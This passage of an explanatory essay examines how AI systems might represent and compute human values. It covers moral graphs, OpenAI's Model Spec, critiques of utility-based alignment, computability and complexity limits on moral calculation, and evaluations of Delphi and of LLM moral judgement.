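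The result was a "moral graph" with 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers used PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, to find the winning value for each context. If one participant judges A wiser than B and another judges C wiser than A, C also gets some of the support that A received. "Informed Autonomy" was the value that women who had considered an abortion expressed most often. It rose in the ranking as the researchers added more people's judgements, though it slipped slightly when they counted only direct votes. The researchers think this suggests that the method can find expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance, but the evidence covers only one value on one question.

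The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 89 per cent of participants thought their own value ended up in a fair position. That is impressive for a topic like abortion, but they were judging the graph, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on it. GPT-4 had also written the stories to present each change as a gain in wisdom, so participants may have approved of the storytelling. The researchers accept that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by writing stories that move between the same two values in each direction.

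Even when the graph has a winning value for a context, a person or another model has to judge which answer fits that value best. The graph also contained a small circle of values, each supposedly wiser than the last, and the researchers ignored the arrows between them. They left about 4 per cent of conflicts without a recommendation. Participants made most of the judgements, but GPT-4 made some when it described the contexts, worded the cards and wrote the stories.

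### Principles in ordinary language

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

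None of the five values has a number. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes one of the document's examples, in which someone asks for help comparing job offers. The model may consider her stated wish for predictable hours, but it should state this assumption and let her correct it. If Anna asked for advice about law and music, the model could use what it remembered about her priorities, and she would still decide how much they mattered.

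The Model Spec settles some conflicts by rank. OpenAI sets limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within what remains. This works a little like a lexicographic utility, but it ranks the people giving instructions rather than the five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't help with difficult cases.

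Mowshowitz also discusses a user who tells the model not to let him order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. Under OpenAI's rule, the model should check with him first, but order the cake if he says he wants it despite his earlier instruction. In writing this rule, OpenAI judged that the user's present wish should outweigh his past one. Parfit's young nobleman, by contrast, asked his wife to hold him to his earlier decision even if he later changed his mind. Mowshowitz would let people bind themselves more firmly.

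Edelman and colleagues object that plain text has too little structure for reliable reasoning about values. Suppose a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A model told to be helpful could give her the answers, refuse so that she learns more, or explain the ideas without answering the questions. *The Specification Trap* makes a similar point about "be helpful and harmless", which names two values that can conflict but doesn't specify which takes priority.

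These objections are stronger against a short slogan than against a long document with examples and an order of authority. But even a long document leaves gaps, which the model has to fill during a conversation using whatever it learned in training. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, and changed the Model Spec in response to some of the disagreements. But people can't tell exactly what a model will do from the Model Spec's principles alone, and OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully follow them.

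### Is utility the wrong starting point?

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that alignment research has adopted a theory of value from economics without examining it. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79 per cent never defined or described values. About 90 per cent treated values as measurable, 82 per cent used preferences in place of values, and 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation. Only 9 per cent specified whose values they referred to.

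The sample probably exaggerates how common preferences and utilities are, because Smart and colleagues drew it from papers that cite four well-known ones, including early work on learning from human feedback. Two readers judging the same paper agreed about 75 per cent of the time on whether it defined values, and only 53 per cent of the time on whether its account of values was "thin" or "thick". The complaint about missing definitions is still fair, but counting how many researchers use utilities can't show that they are wrong to do so.

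*The Specification Trap* argues against relying on any fixed description of values, including principles and lists of utilities. We can't derive what people ought to value from a record of their choices, since a choice may express a deep commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding. If conflicting values have no common measure, there is no correct way to weight them. AI systems also change the circumstances in which people use words like "consent". Suppose an assistant asks permission before every important step, but has also built up a user's trust until she agrees to almost anything. She has consented in one sense but perhaps not in another, and whoever wrote the rule "get consent" may never have had to distinguish the two.

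The paper concludes that a description of values falls into the trap once it stops changing in response to the results of its use. It accepts that fixed descriptions are often good enough for limited tools that people monitor, and it doesn't claim to prove that no fixed description could work. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in both August and October 2026, so the Spec isn't fixed in this sense. But revising a description may not improve it, and people need some idea of what they value to judge whether it did.

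Defenders of utility can reply that we can't avoid weights by refusing to write them down. Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions acts as if she were maximising expected utility. Suppose the employer says she relies on judgement, not weights. If she hires the candidate with (8, 3) over the one with (4, 8), she acts as if she gave productivity more than 5/9 of the weight. If she then prefers (5, 6) to (6, 5), she acts as if she gave it less than half. Either her standards have changed or she cares about something that the scores leave out. With written weights, she and the candidates could have noticed the discrepancy.

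But the utility function the theorem gives her needn't be a weighted sum of her two criteria. She might consistently prefer a balanced candidate with (4, 4) to both (10, 0) and (0, 10). No fixed weights fit both preferences, because the first requires productivity to have less than 40 per cent of the weight and the second requires more than 60. The theorem also assumes that she can rank every pair of options and that no good takes absolute priority over another. People who use incomplete or lexicographic preferences reject one or other of these assumptions. Even if her choices fit a set of weights, we worked those weights out from the choices, so she can't use them to check whether she chose well.

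## Once a value function is defined, can a machine compute it?

Suppose the employer has settled every question about what makes a good candidate, so each candidate has a definite and correct value. A machine may still be unable to work it out, because there are functions that no algorithm can compute. One such function gives the number 1 to every computer program that eventually stops, and 0 to every program that runs for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm finds the right number for every program. Other functions have an algorithm that always finishes, but it may take longer than the age of the universe. A value function could have either problem, so defining one does not guarantee that a machine can compute it in time for a decision.

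### From preferences to a number

If Anna's preferences among gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, a utility function for them exists. Lopez-Wild points out in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* that the usual proof doesn't provide a way to calculate it. The proof shows that the beach is as good as the museum at exactly one probability of sun, but not how to find that probability.

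Lopez-Wild proves that an algorithm can find the utilities if it can list everything Anna ranks above and everything she ranks below any given simple gamble. Suppose she prefers the museum to a 69 per cent chance of sun at the beach, and prefers a 71 per cent chance to the museum. The museum's utility then lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and further comparisons narrow that range as far as we like. The method doesn't need the comparison at exactly 70 per cent, where she has no preference and a program waiting to find one would never stop.

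In *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, Richter and Wong (1996) study a shopper choosing among baskets of goods. They call her preferences computable if an algorithm can confirm every case in which she prefers one basket to another. The algorithm may run forever in other cases. They prove that preferences are computable in this sense exactly when a computable utility function represents them. Indifference is generally not computable, because two utilities may agree in every digit a machine has checked and still differ in the next one.

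The theorem doesn't help with hard choices such as Anna's between law and music, because no single utility function fits her preferences there.

Scoring every option is also easier than finding the best one. Richter and Wong cite examples in which a machine can score every basket the shopper can afford, but no basket it could specify has the highest score. They prove that this can't happen if a mixture of two baskets is always at least as good as the worse of the two.

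### The value of a whole world

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) criticises "reductive utility", the view that a rational agent has a computable function that assigns a number to every complete physical description of the universe. If the agent cares about beauty, the function has to detect beauty in a list of particle positions. An algorithm that finishes has read only part of an infinite description, so the unread part can't make much difference to the result.

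In Demski's example, Anna may press a button on any day. If she ever presses it, the world is worth 10, and if she never does, it is worth −10. A program could check the days one by one and report 10 when it finds a press. In a world without one, it would search forever, because no finite number of days without a press rules out a later one. So no algorithm computes the utility of every complete world, even though the rule can be stated in one sentence.

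Demski's alternative, which comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, gives values to events, such as "Anna presses the button tomorrow", without first valuing whole worlds. If p is the probability that she ever presses the button, its expected utility is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

Suppose Anna starts with a probability of 1/4 that she will press it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never. Her estimates then change as follows:

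| Days without a press | Chance that she ever presses | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |

These numbers are consistent. At the start, there is a 1/4 chance of a press on the first day, worth 10, and a 3/4 chance of moving to the second row, worth −3.3, so the average is 0. Anna can compute every estimate she needs and see that she should press the button now.

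A critical review published with the post doubts that this works in general. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, runs it, and presses the button if it stops. We can simulate each day, but no algorithm can calculate the probability of an eventual press to any accuracy we like, so the expected utility isn't computable. The reviewer also doubts that we need such preferences. With a deadline, even one a million years away, a program could check every day up to the deadline and finish. Demski's argument therefore matters mainly for values that depend on an endless future. Even for those values, coherent estimates don't guarantee good behaviour. Demski concedes that if waiting brought some benefit, an agent could put off pressing the button for ever while always expecting to press it eventually.

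### A hundred billion billion plans

Most decisions have a deadline, so the obstacle is finding the best action in time. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) begins with the easiest case, in which the machine already has a number for how good each action's outcome would be. To find the best of 1,000 actions, it looks up 1,000 numbers.

Combinations are harder, because the value of two actions together may differ from the sum of their separate values, and because order can matter. Warning the neighbours before a demolition is better than warning them afterwards. Six possible actions, each done at most once, make 1,956 ordered plans, and ten make 9,864,100. If an adviser has 10 choices at each of 20 steps, there are

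10²⁰ = 100,000,000,000,000,000,000

plans. A computer that scored a billion plans a second would need about 3,200 years, and adding one more step would make it 32,000.

The best plan can be easy to find even when there are many. There are an enormous number of ways to drive across a country, but a route planner finds the quickest in moments because it doesn't check them one by one. If the value of each of the adviser's 20 steps didn't depend on the others, she could find the best plan by choosing the best option at each step, which would take only 200 evaluations.

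We need a different kind of argument to show that no such shortcut exists. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of its size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve this quickly, and NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution this quickly. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so unless P and NP turn out to be the same, no algorithm can solve every case of it this quickly.

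Stenseke applies these ideas to the tasks that moral theories set:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose the best of n actions whose values are known | About n steps |
| Calculate the probability of an outcome from a network of causes | NP-hard, even approximately |
| Find the best plan for a fixed period with incomplete information | PSPACE-complete, probably harder than anything in NP |
| Find the best plan for an endless future with incomplete information | No algorithm solves every case |
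| Decide whether a set of rules in first-order logic is consistent | No algorithm solves every case |

The second task covers much of tracing the consequences of an act. In Stenseke's example, a public holiday affects how many operators are at a railway station, staffing and rain affect how stressed they are, and stress affects whether a trolley runs away. If each event had only one cause, a machine could work along the chain quickly. When many causes feed into many effects, the calculation can become as hard as any problem in NP. We could leave out some causes to make the calculation tractable, but then the machine may get the probabilities wrong.

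The last task shows that we can't avoid the problem just by giving the machine rules instead of consequences. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, which is right if a perfect machine has to solve every possible case exactly. But these results describe how difficult the hardest cases become as problems grow, and a nurse with six possible actions has only 1,956 plans to consider.

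### What changed in October 2026

Some estimates of how long hard problems must take relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns a problem called 3-SAT, which asks whether we can meet a list of conditions that each offer up to three alternatives, such as "Anna comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays away". The hypothesis said that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of yes-or-no choices, n. In October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported in their blog *Computational Complexity*, OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false. According to the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), an OpenAI model found an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as

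exp(n / √log n).

If we ignore constants and take n as 1,000, the exponent falls from 1,000 to about 380. That is a huge improvement, but the computation still takes about 10¹⁶⁵ steps.

Any claim that a moral planning problem needs exponential time has lost its support if it assumed the hypothesis, but the results in the table didn't assume it. Stenseke treats NP-hard problems as intractable because he assumes that P and NP differ, which is unproven. Even if P and NP turned out to be equal, planning with incomplete information might still be intractable, and the problems that no algorithm can solve would be unaffected.

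### People can't do it either

One reply is that people face the same limits and still make moral decisions. Nobody traces all the consequences of a promise before making it. Like Bentham, many later utilitarians treat their principle as a standard for judging acts rather than a procedure for choosing them. An act can be right by that standard even if no one could have calculated that it was.

This reply works against the claim that machines can't make moral decisions because the exact calculation is intractable. But someone who builds a machine needs a procedure as well as a standard. Stenseke proposes the Moral Tractability Thesis, which holds that a moral theory meant to guide action should require only computations the agent can carry out. A driver with two seconds to react might do better by following a simple rule than by starting a calculation she can't finish.

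It can be hard to say how good an approximation has to be. Suppose an algorithm guarantees a plan at least half as good as the best one. If the best plan would save 100 lives, the algorithm may return one that saves 50. Whether to accept that plan or search for another hour depends on how bad the delay would be, which is another value judgement. Even if the value function already accounts for delay, the machine has to decide how long to calculate, which also takes time.

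### Predicting a verdict

A machine can avoid the search by predicting what people would say about an act. The best-known attempt is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, started with a language model already trained on common-sense questions and trained it further on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Delphi takes a short description and returns a verdict. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

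The published version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), describes Delphi as a system for predicting the judgements of American participants, who were mostly white and educated. On situations it hadn't seen, Delphi matched their labels 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 79.5 per cent for the later GPT-4. But GPT-3 rose to 82.8 per cent when the prompt included examples, so part of Delphi's lead probably came from training on labels from the same set.

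Members of the public soon found verdicts that were harder to defend. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called it okay to spend 15 million dollars on Christmas presents for one's children, and gave a negative verdict only at 15 billion. Visitors also got racist and sexist answers, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. In their own tests, Jiang and colleagues found that Delphi had pervasive biases and limited cultural awareness. They released the judgements as a record of what the participants thought, without endorsing them.

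Delphi has learned which descriptions people tend to approve of, and it can answer quickly because it doesn't trace the consequences of killing the bear. Learning this is an achievement, since a small change of wording can reverse the verdict, but it is different from evaluating the act. Similarly, a court reporter may predict a judge's sentences accurately without any view about what the defendants deserve.

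Suppose raters judge 100 cases and get 10 of them wrong because of a shared prejudice. A machine that predicts all their judgements scores 100 per cent agreement and makes the same 10 mistakes. A machine that judges every case correctly scores only 90 per cent. So high agreement is evidence of good judgement only to the extent that we already trust the raters. We also can't tell from Delphi's 92.8 per cent agreement how many of the disagreements were Delphi's errors and how many were the raters'.

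### Same answer, different grounds

Later researchers have tested general language models in similar ways. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes tests based on the Moral Machine, a large online study that asked people around the world what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident. Larger models came close to people's overall preferences but expressed them far more rigidly. If 60 per cent of people would have the car swerve, a model that always swerves matches the majority, but its answers don't show that people were divided. The models' answers also depended on the language of the prompt, and matched the preferences of some languages' speakers much better than others.

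In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon and Centa Strahovnik (2026) asked people and models to judge 500 cases and give their reasons. The models often agreed with the majority verdict, but even when they did, they differed systematically from people in how much they appealed to considerations such as harm, respect, justice and keeping promises.

Reasons that support the same verdict in one case can support different verdicts in the next. Suppose Anna promised to visit her grandmother but stayed at home. One judge says this was wrong because she broke a promise, and another because her grandmother was hurt. If the grandmother had forgotten about the visit, the first judge would still object, but the second might not. Stated reasons are also imperfect evidence of how a verdict was reached, since both people and models can give a reason that played no part in it.

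*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026) therefore distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter. An account of the paper from the University of Alabama at Birmingham uses the example of a model that decides who receives an organ transplant. Suppose the sickest patient in every test case has also waited the longest. A model that ranks patients only by waiting time would then agree with doctors who rank them only by sickness, and nobody would notice the difference until a patient who had just joined the list urgently needed a transplant.
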